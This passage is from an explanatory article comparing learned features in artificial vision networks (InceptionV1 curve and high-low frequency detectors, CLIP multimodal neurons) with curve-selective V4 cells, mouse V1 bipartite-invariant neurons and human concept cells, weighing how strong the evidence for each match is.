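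Some neurons in the second layer respond to an edge regardless of which side is brighter, and they also tolerate small shifts in its position. The Circuits researchers named them complex Gabors because they resemble complex cells. They receive excitation from several Gabor filters with similar orientations, including pairs with opposite signs. Their tolerance to shifts comes partly from pooling, which engineers built into the network. Pooling works on one filter's output at a time, so the network had to learn the weights that combine opposite filters. The response to edges of either sign is therefore better evidence of convergence than the tolerance to shifts.

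In the third layer, about a quarter of the neurons respond most strongly to a single longer line, and others respond to corners or very small curves. Their weights combine short Gabor segments, placed end to end or at slight angles, to form these shapes.

### The evidence that curve detectors detect curves

The fifth layer of InceptionV1, mixed3b, contains the network's best-studied family, ten neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. The network takes images 224 pixels wide, so these curves are large compared with the edges in the first layer. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation, and together the ten cover the full 360 degrees, with some gaps. Covering 180 degrees would be enough for bars, which look the same after half a turn, but a curve then bows the other way.

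Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four rest on the neurons' responses:

1. Images optimised to excite the neurons contain curves. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the response, so this evidence is causal.
2. The ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves in its preferred orientation, while those that excite it moderately tend to contain flawed or tilted ones.
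3. Drawn curves excite the neurons across different backgrounds, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly.
4. When a photograph that excites one neuron rotates, that neuron gradually stops responding and the next in the family starts.

The remaining three come from the weights:

5. The connections into the neurons form a recognisable method of finding curves.
6. Later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to shapes with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
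7. A network with weights set by hand according to this method behaves much like the original.

The results from photographs are the least clear. One of the Circuits researchers sorted more than 800 photographs by eye, without seeing how strongly a chosen curve neuron had responded to them. That neuron was active in only 11% of cases across the dataset. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for about 55% of its total activation, a modest share for a neuron called a curve detector. Some of the remainder probably reflects labelling mistakes, because a closer look at what had activated the neuron revealed faint curves that the researcher had missed.

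Drawings avoid that difficulty because the experimenter knows exactly what is in them. The best drawn curves raised responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. But changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice could shift the responses by several standard deviations. The responses are strong evidence of what usually excites these neurons, but they do not rule out a second, rare kind of stimulus, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge.

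Curve detectors also respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, arranged like the teeth of a comb. The Circuits researchers considered several explanations, including the spokes of wheels and the markings on clocks, but did not settle on one.

### How the network builds a curve

Curve detectors in mixed3b receive most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The connection from each earlier detector to a mixed3b neuron has one weight for each position in a 5 × 5 grid, and the neuron sums the weighted activities over all detectors and positions.

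If the earlier and later detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve across the grid, with weights near or below zero around it. The later neuron therefore receives excitation at each point along its curve from an earlier detector that fits the tangent there. An earlier detector with a slightly different orientation has stronger weights towards the end of the curve that it fits better. Detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the curve.

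In a simplified case, a neuron has zero bias and weights of +1 from the matching detector at five positions along an arc and −1 from the opposing detector at the same positions. A complete matching curve activates the matching detector at all five positions, for a total of 5. A short fragment that activates it at one position gives 1. If a curve bowing the other way activates the opposing detector at two positions, the total is −2, and the rectifier sets the output to zero. The neuron therefore responds more strongly to a long curve than to a fragment, and doesn't respond to a curve that bows the wrong way.

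The other neurons in the family have the same pattern of weights, rotated to fit each neuron's orientation, so a researcher who understands one has done most of the work of understanding the rest. The drawings of these weights simplify the network slightly. InceptionV1 compresses the input into fewer channels, applies a rectifier, and then applies the 5 × 5 filters. Olah and colleagues multiplied the compression weights and the filter weights together and ignored the rectifier, so the drawings could in principle be misleading.

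*Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, tested an account of how InceptionV1 detects curves by building a network by hand. In the method the researchers had read from InceptionV1, Gabor filters form short lines, these form longer lines and early curves, and those form the final curve detectors. They wrote a small program that used this method to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, about 50,000 numbers in all. When they showed synthetic curves to both networks, the hand-built neurons approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

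The copy worked less well than the original with different colours and textures. Its success shows that the proposed method can produce the shape tuning, but the original evidently has other mechanisms that the method leaves out. Few claims about brain circuits have passed such a demanding test, because nobody can rebuild a piece of cortex from a description and compare the two.

Neurons in later layers appear to combine the outputs of curve detectors. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) examined a neuron that detects concentric circles. The researchers presented quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and rotations, then removed weights while preserving the neuron's response to a chosen set of arcs. Responses to arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets of weights, but responses to arcs of different sizes at the same rotation depended on the same set. This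 is consistent with a circle detector that combines inputs that each respond to curves at a particular orientation across a range of radii. However, responses to right-angled corners at different rotations also depended on separate weights, so the inputs may respond to more than curves.

### One family or one continuous feature

The ten neurons cover some orientations poorly. Part of the explanation is that other neurons in the layer respond to curves in two very different orientations, which looks like superposition. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tested this with sparse autoencoders, which apply Olshausen and Field's idea to a network's activity instead of image patches.

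The autoencoder recovered features that closely matched the known curve neurons, and others that filled the gaps between them. One neuron that preferred two orientations split into three features: a curve detector for each orientation and a leftover detector for both. When Gorton trained further autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty, the double feature weakened and the two single ones grew, which suggests that the double feature was an artifact of the method. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, so it does not show how often neurons split this cleanly.

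Fel and colleagues went further and argued that separate curve detectors, whether neurons or autoencoder features, are slices of one continuous feature. Their method lets a feature occupy a block of several directions instead of one. A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation. As the curve turns through an angle θ, the block's activity traces a closed loop, which they divided into harmonics:

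m(θ) = u₁ cos θ + v₁ sin θ + u₂ cos 2θ + v₂ sin 2θ + u₃ cos 3θ + v₃ sin 3θ + …

Each u and v is a fixed direction in the layer's activity. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. Enough harmonics can describe any loop, so the result is informative because just three captured 89%, far from what the researchers' random baseline produced.

This description explains why some curve neurons in earlier layers respond strongly at one orientation and again, more weakly, half a turn away. The function cos 2θ has equal peaks at 0° and 180°, so a neuron whose tuning includes the second harmonic will have a second peak. Adding the first harmonic can remove that peak. For example, cos θ + cos 2θ equals 2 at 0° and 0 at 180°. The curve neurons in mixed3b have only one peak.

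The continuous view loosens the criterion for a match between a network and a brain. If the ten neurons' preferred orientations are samples from a continuous loop, a monkey cell whose preferred orientation falls between two of them is not evidence against a shared feature. The useful comparison is therefore between the whole family of neurons in the network and the whole family of cells in the monkey.

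### Curve detectors in other networks

Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. These networks are all convolutional, so they share a lot of built-in structure. A vision transformer is a harder test of whether different networks learn the same features, because it cuts an image into square patches and combines them using attention, a learned way of passing information between patches.

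*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in vision transformers too. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. In the second layer of one transformer, they found features that each responded to curves at a particular angle and together covered the full range of angles.

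They then traced what activates a feature for the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features contributed to a line detector, line detectors contributed to a simple curve detector, and both contributed to the upper-half feature. The sequence resembles the one in InceptionV1, and nobody designed it into the transformer. But the method averages each feature over all the patches, which discards where in the image each line detector was active. It also estimates influence from gradients, without following the attention steps. The result therefore supports the idea that both networks build curve detectors in a similar order, but it doesn't show whether the transformer also arranges the curve detector's inputs along the tangent of the curve.

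### Curvature in area V4

Neuroscientists knew of curve-selective cells long before anyone examined InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the Circuits thread, describes curve detectors as a natural feature for a vision system to have and contrasts them with high-low frequency detectors, which the researchers had not expected to find. People therefore recognised the match between curve-selective cells and the network's curve detectors after the fact, so it is not the successful prediction that researchers hoped for in "Zoom In".

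The best-known recordings come from V4. In studies published in 2001 and 2002, Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor showed monkeys simple closed shapes whose outlines combined convex and concave pieces in many arrangements. They varied the pieces separately to find which part of the outline a neuron responded to. Many V4 neurons responded most strongly to a particular curvature at a particular place on the object, such as a sharp bulge at the lower left, even in shapes that otherwise looked quite different.

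Tang and colleagues later used optical and calcium imaging to map where such neurons lie in V4. They found patches less than a millimetre across in which neurons preferred curved contours to straight ones, and these patches tended to lie apart from those selective for the orientation of straight lines. Gorton notes a loosely similar grouping in InceptionV1, where curve detectors are concentrated in the one branch of mixed3b that uses 5 × 5 filters. But larger filters suit large shapes, so this grouping may have a cause unrelated to that of the grouping in cortex.

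V4 neurons and InceptionV1's curve detectors both respond selectively to curved contours, and individual neurons within each group prefer different curves. The curve detectors tolerate a wide range of radii and are most sensitive to which way a curve bows, while the V4 neurons that Pasupathy and Connor described are tuned to the degree of curvature and to where the curve lies relative to the rest of the object.

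Many shapes fit both kinds of tuning. The top of a disc, for instance, is both an upward-bowing curve and a convex part at the top of an object. The outline of an arched notch cut into the underside of a block also bows upward, so it should excite the same artificial curve detector, whose response depends little on the colour and brightness on either side. But a V4 neuron tuned to convex curvature at the top of an object should respond little, because the notch is concave and at the bottom. Fel and colleagues expect the richer V4 code, which combines curvature with position, to appear in deeper layers of the network, but this remains a prediction.

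The resemblance may include the odd preference for comb-like lines. The Circuits researchers point to a macaque V4 neuron for which another team had optimised images, much as in feature visualization. One of the most effective images was a circular shape with lines sticking out of it. They rightly call this evidence weak, since it comes from a single neuron and they had no agreed explanation for the preference even in their own network.

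Researchers have begun to use artificial networks to form hypotheses about V4's wiring. *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models* builds on earlier findings that the third layer of networks such as AlexNet models V4 responses best. It traces how neurons in that layer depend on the second layer, and how the second layer depends on the Gabor-like filters of the first. One resulting hypothesis, which could be tested in monkeys, is that V4 neurons encoding fragments of three-dimensional shape should get nearly all their input from filters for light–dark contrast rather than colour.

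V4 could also detect curves with wiring quite different from InceptionV1's. *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape* proposes that the brain detects curves directly from edge filters, using "arclets" that each combine three Gabor filters placed along a circle, with a constant turning angle from one to the next. The model has six scales, each with six turning angles in either direction and one for a straight line. InceptionV1 instead goes through intermediate line and curve detectors and adds inhibition from curves that bow the other way. The two designs could still have much the same tuning for smooth curves.

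To decide between them in V4, researchers would have to identify the cells that send input to a curvature-tuned neuron, measure what those cells respond to, and find out whether cells preferring the opposite curve inhibit it. Bae and colleagues' reconstruction of mouse visual cortex combines wiring and response data of this kind. Nobody has yet compared the curve circuit in InceptionV1 with its possible counterpart in V4 in this way.

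## High-low frequency detectors and a similar kind of cell in mouse cortex

Unlike curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors were first found in an artificial network. The Circuits researchers described them in 2021, and a team recording neural activity in mice later reported cells with a similar preference.

Spatial frequency is how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. Fur and small print have a high spatial frequency, while an out-of-focus background has a low one. A high-low frequency detector responds when one side of its receptive field contains fine texture and the other side contains a coarse pattern.

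### The artificial detectors

InceptionV1 has fifteen high-low frequency detectors in its fourth layer, mixed3a. The evidence in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* comes from optimised images, photographs and synthetic patterns. The researchers optimised several images for the same neuron at once and rewarded differences among them. The images varied in detail, but all had fine texture on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. This procedure would probably have revealed anything else that the neuron responded to equally well.

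Many of the photographs that excited the neurons most showed a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others showed the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. Some of the changes in frequency did not coincide with the edge of an object, so these neurons do not respond only to object boundaries.

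In the synthetic patterns, the researchers varied the orientation of the dividing line and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and the family covered all 360 degrees. As with curves, the full range is needed because half a turn swaps the fine and coarse sides.

### How the network builds and uses them

The weights show that InceptionV1 builds high-low frequency detectors mostly by spatially arranging parts that have no orientation. Its curve detectors, by contrast, are built from line detectors, which already have one. The strongest inputs to the high-low frequency detectors from the previous layer fall into two groups, one responding more strongly to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. All the high-low frequency detectors use the same two groups, in different spatial arrangements.

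The researchers checked this grouping by factorising the weights. If W_d(p, c) is the weight from earlier neuron c at position p to detector d, the factorisation approximates it as

W_d(p, c) ≈ A_d(p) × H(c) + B_d(p) × L(c)

H and L describe two weighted mixtures of earlier neurons. The weights are never negative and are the same for every detector. A_d and B_d, which can be positive or negative, give the places where each mixture excites or inhibits detector d. The calculation uses no information about frequency, but when the researchers presented textures of different frequencies, one mixture responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of the texture's orientation.

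In a simplified detector with one position on each side, A might be −1 on the left and +1 on the right, and B the reverse. Suppose each mixture outputs 1 where its preferred texture appears and 0 elsewhere. Coarse texture on the left and fine texture on the right then give 1 + 1 = 2. Fine texture on both sides gives −1 + 1 = 0. Fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right give −1 − 1 = −2, which the rectifier turns into zero. The inhibition therefore makes the neuron respond to a change in frequency rather than to fine texture alone.

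The factorisation has two weaknesses. It ignores the nonlinear steps between layers when tracing connections across more than one layer. InceptionV1 also compresses its signals into a few channels just before mixed3a, which may have made the two mixtures unusually distinct, but the researchers found similar pairs in other networks, including ones without this compression.

In the next layer, the detectors mainly help to find boundaries. Of the 20 neurons there with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help detect some kind of boundary. One responds to vertical boundaries by combining edges, colour contrasts and line endings with changes in frequency across a vertical line. It gives similar weight to the change whichever side has the higher frequency. High-low frequency detectors also inhibit some later neurons, which helps those neurons pick out continuous regions.

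AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 have similar families of detectors, located between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places also has candidates. But a brain would be a more independent case, because all these networks are convolutional and learned from photographs, in which a sharp subject often stands out against a blurred background.

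### A search for what mouse neurons ignore

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) investigated which changes to an image a V1 neuron tolerates while its response stays high. They call this tolerance invariance. Earlier researchers had used varying stripes to discover that complex cells tolerate shifts, so they could have missed any invariance that stripes do not reveal. Ding and colleagues wanted a method that did not require guessing the relevant property in advance.

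On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each and used calcium imaging to record thousands of neurons in layers 2/3 of V1. Overnight, they trained a digital twin of these neurons. It had a three-layer convolutional network shared by all the neurons and separate readout weights for each, with corrections for eye position, running and pupil size. On photographs held back from training, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71 after correction for noise, across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice.

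They then used the twin to find each neuron's most exciting input. Starting from 20 noisy copies of that image, a program changed the copies to minimise

L = (1/20) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ × min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, and r* is the predicted response to the most exciting input. The first term falls to zero once every image reaches 85% of r*. The second term rewards the distance d, measured in pixels, between the two most similar images in the set. If the program had rewarded the average distance instead, it could have produced tight clusters of nearly identical images. The researchers tried many values of λ and used the largest one that kept every image above the 85% threshold. They call the resulting images varied exciting inputs.

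As expected, the method produced nearly identical images for simulated simple cells and stripes in different positions for simulated complex cells. Mouse neurons covered a continuous range between these extremes. Some responded well to any crop from a particular texture. Many others had a receptive field with two parts. The 20 images were much the same in one part and contained different crops of a single texture in the other. Ding and colleagues named this bipartite invariance.

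### Returning the images to the mice

The next day, the researchers showed the images to the same neurons. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes this step as moving beyond correlation towards causal evidence. Even if the test succeeds, the neuron may not compute its response in the same way as the twin.

In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied inputs produced 75% of the response to the most exciting input, compared with the 85% target set for the twin. Resemblance to the most exciting input alone cannot explain these responses, because images closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied inputs produced weaker ones. Images made by random changes produced only 55% of the response to the varied inputs, and patches of natural photographs produced 63%.

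Ding and colleagues then tested the two-part description directly by building images from the formula

image = m_V × T + m_F × M

M is the most exciting input, and T is a texture optimised so that random crops from it excite the neuron. The masks m_V and m_F select the variable and fixed parts of the receptive field. Images built this way produced 86% of the response to the varied inputs, while crops of a texture that filled the whole receptive field produced only 31%. Most of these neurons therefore need a specific pattern in one part of the receptive field and tolerate shifts only in the other.

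Both parts contribute to the response. Blanking the fixed part of the most exciting input reduced the response to 74%, and blanking the variable part reduced it to 33%. In the two-part images, replacing the fixed pattern with patches of random photographs reduced the response to 55%, and replacing the texture with another neuron's texture reduced it to 74%. The neurons evidently prefer particular patterns rather than any coarse pattern beside any fine one.

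Calcium imaging can mix signals from neighbouring cells, which might create a false two-part receptive field. To check for this, the researchers recorded from six more mice with electrodes and found similar levels of invariance. They also found that eye movements and the usual division of a receptive field into centre and surround could not explain the result. Most experiments that showed images back to the mice used neurons selected for high invariance, but a test on randomly chosen neurons with reliable, well-predicted responses gave consistent results.

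### Frequency and object boundaries

The resemblance to high-low frequency detectors depends on the frequencies in the two parts. Frequency is hard to analyse in small, irregular windows, so Ding and colleagues compared the frequencies indirectly. They filled the fixed part with crops of the variable part's texture and checked whether the median frequency of the whole image rose. It rose for about 77% of 1,200 randomly selected neurons and fell for about 5%. The procedure divides every neuron's receptive field into two parts, so these percentages describe V1 neurons in general, not a separate class of two-part cells.

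To study boundaries, the researchers ran over a million crops through the twin, taken from photographs of birds whose outlines people had already marked. For 51% of neurons, the bird and its background lined up with the two parts of the receptive field better in the most exciting crops than in random ones. For 5%, they lined up worse.

The researchers then replaced the birds and backgrounds with stripes. They made four equally large sets of images, with stripes that differed across the outline in frequency, in orientation, in both or in neither. For 99.1% of neurons, the most exciting crop came from one of the three sets with a difference. The stripes in that set differed in frequency alone for 39.2% of all neurons, in orientation alone for 21.6% and in both for 38.3%.

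The preference for boundaries is strong compared with chance, under which a neuron would choose a boundary set about 75% of the time. The preference for differences in frequency is weaker. Two of the three boundary sets had such a difference, so about 67% of choices among the three would include one by chance, and 78% did. Differences in orientation were present in 60% of these choices, slightly below chance.

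Another test suggests that frequency plays a limited role. The researchers filled one part of the receptive field with 10,000 different photographic crops while leaving the other part unchanged. Predicted responses tended to rise with the frequency of crops in the variable part and fall with the frequency of crops in the fixed part, as the comparison with artificial detectors would suggest. But the median correlations were only 0.09 and −0.14. Squaring them gives the share of variation that frequency accounts for, which is about 2% or less for a typical neuron, so most of the effect must come from other properties of the pattern.

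All these boundary results are predictions of the digital twin, a convolutional network trained on responses to photographs, which could have introduced a preference that the mouse neurons lack. As a control, Ding and colleagues trained the same kind of network on simulated simple and complex cells and repeated the analysis. The frequency difference between the two parts was very small, and most of the simulated cells preferred plain stripes without a boundary. Convolutional architecture alone therefore does not produce the preference found in the mouse twins. The varied inputs also remained similar when the researchers changed the twin's architecture or the method of making the images.

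*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, another study based on digital twins, lists its reliance on predicted responses as its main limitation. To support the predictions, it cites earlier experiments in which twins correctly predicted which images excite neurons, as well as agreement between different models. That agreement is reassuring, but it cannot reveal an error that all the models share.

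Experiments in mouse brains confirmed the model's predictions about the exciting images and the two-part structure, but the boundary tests did not involve recordings. Summaries of the work can lose this distinction. For example, in the Bernstein Network's press release *How mice see* (2026), co-author Alexander Ecker says that experiments in real mouse brains confirmed the properties predicted by the model.

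### How closely the two match

Ding and colleagues write that the property they found in mouse neurons "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that the two kinds of vision system may share a feature for detecting boundaries. With the striped birds, the mouse neurons' variable and fixed parts lined up with fine and coarse regions, not consistently with bird and background. This is an important similarity to the artificial detectors, which also respond to changes in frequency even where no object ends.

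The mouse cells tolerate shifts in only one part of the receptive field, whereas InceptionV1's detectors should tolerate changes to the pattern on both sides, because they draw on general responses to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, the 2025 preprint of the mouse study, reports results for an alternative model closer to this description, in which both parts of the receptive field are filled with movable crops, each from its own texture. In the digital twin, these images produced only 69% of the response to images with one fixed part, so the model that more closely resembles the artificial detector describes the mouse neurons less well.

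The preprint made a stronger claim than the published paper. Its abstract proposed that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems", and its discussion described a "striking resemblance". The published abstract does not mention artificial networks. The more cautious wording suits the evidence better, since both versions report the same main measurements and this one resemblance does not establish a general rule.

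### Whether the network predicted the cell

The mouse result partly meets the standard in "Zoom In", which was that an artificial network should predict a feature later found in a brain. Researchers found the artificial feature first, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ended by suggesting that frequency detection might be common in natural as well as artificial vision.

That suggestion did not specify a species, a brain area or a tuning curve, so almost any cell sensitive to changes in frequency could have counted as a success. Ding and colleagues did not set out to test it. Their open-ended search has the advantage that they did not choose stimuli to produce a match, but they also did not decide in advance how similar a cell would have to be to count as a match.

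A neuroscientist could also have proposed a cell that responds to frequency boundaries without looking inside an artificial network. Ding and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Victor Klymenko and Naomi Weisstein on how differences in spatial frequency help people separate objects from backgrounds. People often see the finer region as the object. The mouse cells are encouraging for universality, but they do not confirm a specific and surprising prediction.

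Researchers could begin a direct test without animals by applying the varied-input method to InceptionV1's fifteen detectors and, for comparison, to other neurons in the same layer. If the resulting images varied on both sides of the dividing line, the artificial detectors would differ from the mouse cells in the way expected from their weights. If only the fine side varied, the match would be closer than it now appears.

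To test the mouse cells, the researchers could show mice the synthetic patterns used on InceptionV1, at constant contrast. A true counterpart to the artificial detector should respond strongly to its preferred combination of fine and coarse patterns, and much less to either pattern alone or to the mirror image. Shifting only the coarse pattern would be especially informative, because the artificial detector should keep responding while the two-part cell should respond less.

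Comparing the circuits would also require wiring data. Ding and colleagues have already used Bae and colleagues' reconstruction of mouse cortex to study 706 connected pairs of V1 neurons, though only 19 neurons served as senders. The receiving neuron tended to be more invariant than the sender, by 0.16 on their index, compared with 0.14 for pairs that were close enough to connect but did not. This small difference fits the idea that the cortex builds invariance in steps. To find a counterpart of InceptionV1's circuit, researchers would need to trace many inputs to the same two-part cell and determine whether inputs that respond most to fine texture excite it on one side and inhibit it on the other.

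## Multimodal neurons in CLIP and concept cells in the human brain

Edge, curve and frequency detectors respond to patterns of light and dark. Concept cells, in the human medial temporal lobe, respond to one person, place or thing, even in pictures that look very different. In 2021 researchers reported artificial neurons with a similar property in CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. The two kinds of neuron respond to similar things, but they differ in timing, selectivity and their role in the system around them.

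### The search for concept cells

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded neurons in eight epilepsy patients through fine wires at the tips of implanted electrodes. The neurons were in the hippocampus, the amygdala and two neighbouring areas of cortex. Doctors had chosen the electrode positions on medical grounds alone. In earlier recordings, the researchers had noticed a neuron that responded only to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton, and they wanted to know how common such neurons were.

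A session lasted about half an hour, so the researchers worked in two stages. First, usually in the morning, they showed the patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. They quickly analysed the recordings to find which pictures had excited at least one neuron. In the second session, they showed three to eight different views of each person, landmark, animal or object in those pictures. The patient saw about 89 pictures in this session, each shown six times for one second, and pressed a key to indicate whether each one contained a human face.

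The researchers counted spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared. A response had to exceed the average baseline by five standard deviations and include at least two spikes. About a third of the 993 recorded units were single neurons, and the rest were small groups of neurons whose spikes the software could not separate. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and a typical responsive unit reacted to only 2.8% of the pictures.

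The researchers also had to show that a unit responded to a subject rather than to one photograph. They calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random picture of the subject excites the unit more than a random picture of anything else. A value of 0.5 means no preference, and 1 means perfect separation. They repeated the calculation for 99 random groups of pictures and called a unit invariant only if the real subject's value was higher than that of every random group. Of the 132 units, 51 met this criterion.

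The most famous of them, in one patient's left hippocampus, responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and to none of the other 80 pictures, which included some of her with Brad Pitt. Its score was 1, meaning that every picture of her alone produced a stronger response than every other picture. In a different patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry". It did not respond to other images of Catwoman. A shared visual pattern could not explain why the neuron responded to both Berry's face and her written name.

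In another example, one unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and a Baha'i temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House. The responses seem to reflect the patient's belief, but the mistake also suggests that the buildings looked alike to the patient. Visual similarity could therefore explain the unit's responses to the photographs, though not its response to the words "Sydney Opera".

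The researchers showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, but only eight of the 132 responsive units (6%) responded to a subject and its name but to no other name. The Halle Berry cell is therefore an extreme case, although people often describe it as typical.

For *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), Quian Quiroga's team added speech, testing neurons with three pictures of a subject, its written name and its spoken name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes two of the results. A neuron in the hippocampus responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another, in the entorhinal cortex, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, to his written name and to a computer voice pronouncing it.

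### Few neurons for each concept, but more than one

These neurons resemble the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds to one person and nothing else. Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected that interpretation, partly because eight of their invariant units responded to two different subjects. They also reasoned that if each neuron responded to only one subject in the world, they would have been very unlikely to find that subject with so few pictures.

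Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), put numbers on this argument. Let a be the fraction of all the things a person can recognise to which a given neuron responds. If the neuron responds to s of S pictures, and every value of a was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

p(a | s) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × aˢ × (1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. Suppose a neuron responds to one picture in 100. The most likely value of a is then 1%, and the average over all possible values is about 2%. For someone who recognises 10,000 things, that is 100 or 200 of them. A neuron that responds to a single celebrity in the laboratory may therefore respond to many other people and objects outside it.

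Waydo and colleagues extended the calculation to neurons recorded together, including those that never responded, and applied it to 1,425 units from 11 patients. Their average estimate of a was 0.54%. They assumed that the region has about a billion neurons and that a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 objects. The coding would then be sparse but far from one neuron per object, since a typical object would activate about five million neurons and each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 objects.

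The same paper's figures make grandmother cells look unlikely. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If each unit responded to just one of 10,000 things, the researchers should have found a responsive unit about once in three sessions, since 42 × 88 / 10,000 is 0.37. They found about eight per session. They had deliberately used familiar faces, which would raise the number of responsive units, but familiarity would have to raise it about twentyfold to explain the difference.

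The estimate of 0.54% is less certain. The model assumes that all neurons are equally selective, and it predicted about 16 responsive units per session, twice as many as the researchers found. Its prediction for the number of pictures that excited at least one unit was nearly right, so the responses were evidently concentrated in fewer neurons than the model predicts. Waydo and colleagues regard their figure as an upper limit, partly because many neurons near an electrode stay silent throughout a session and are not counted.

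### Concept cells and memory

Hippocampal neurons in rodents and monkeys usually change their responses when the surroundings or the task changes, which could help keep similar memories separate. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human neurons do the same. Nine patients learned short stories about people or places for which the researchers had already found a responsive neuron. Each person appeared in two stories. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and meets Jackie Chan.

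Of 737 units, 33 responded more strongly to one of the two subjects while the patients learned the stories. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories about its preferred subject. A program that used the activity of all the units identified the subject of a story 84% of the time but the story itself only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The patients then retold the stories from memory. Of the 22 units recorded at this stage, 16 still distinguished the two subjects, but none distinguished the stories. The firing of these 16 rose before the patient said the name.

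If concept cells do not record the context, other neurons have to. A team at the University of Bonn found candidates by asking patients to compare pictures to answer different questions, such as "Bigger?" or "More expensive?". The study covered 16 patients and 3,109 neurons, according to Infobae's *Cómo el cerebro humano separa el contenido del contexto para poder recordar* (2026). Some neurons responded to a picture regardless of the question (content neurons), others to a question regardless of the picture (context neurons), and few to a combination. During the experiment, the firing of a content neuron began to predict the firing of a context neuron a few tens of milliseconds later. In SciTechDaily's *Rewriting the Rules*, Florian Mormann, one of the researchers, describes this as a "biscuit" neuron seeming to learn to stimulate the "Bigger?" neuron. The timing fits that description, but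 the correlation does not show that the two neurons are connected.

*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports a similar separation during sleep. The reactivation of concept neurons reflected what a memory contained but not the order of events.

Context does affect other responses in the hippocampus. Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, found that responses to a word also reflect the words before it, with weights that correlate with the attention weights in AI models. The two findings are compatible because a word's meaning depends on the words around it much more than a person's identity depends on the setting.

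### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of an image network, which is a convolutional ResNet in the versions discussed here, and a text network, which is a transformer. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the two lists have the same length, so a program can measure how similar an image is to a caption.

CLIP's training is contrastive, which means that it rewards the network for telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. The training program takes a batch of N images from the internet with their captions and computes the similarity sᵢⱼ of every image i to every caption j. It then adjusts both networks to minimise

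L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [log(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)) + log(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ))]

The first logarithm measures how well the network picks the right caption for image i, and the second measures how well it picks the right image for caption i. Suppose a batch contains only a photograph of a dog, a photograph of a pizza and their captions. If matching pairs have a similarity of 2 and mismatched pairs a similarity of 0, the network gives each correct match a probability of 0.88, and L is 0.13. If all four similarities are equal, the probability is 0.5 and L is 0.69.

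CLIP can lower L by detecting anything in an image that helps to identify its caption. A caption may mention Spider-Man whether the image is a film still, a comic or a poster with his name on it, so representing these images similarly helps to lower L, as does reading the text in them. Nobody set out to teach CLIP to read, and Alec Radford, who developed the model, was the first to notice that it could. An earlier version, trained to write captions instead of matching them to images, had similar features, so the contrastive formula is probably less important than the pairing of images with language.

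### Finding and testing the neurons

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder, which has roughly 2,560 neurons in the model they studied most. Two team members found the first multimodal neuron while looking through dataset examples. It responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, spiders, and an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

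The researchers also optimised images to excite each neuron. With a multimodal neuron, this technique tends to produce a muddle of faces and letters, or only one of the two. They therefore steered the optimisation towards a chosen theme, such as text, by maximising

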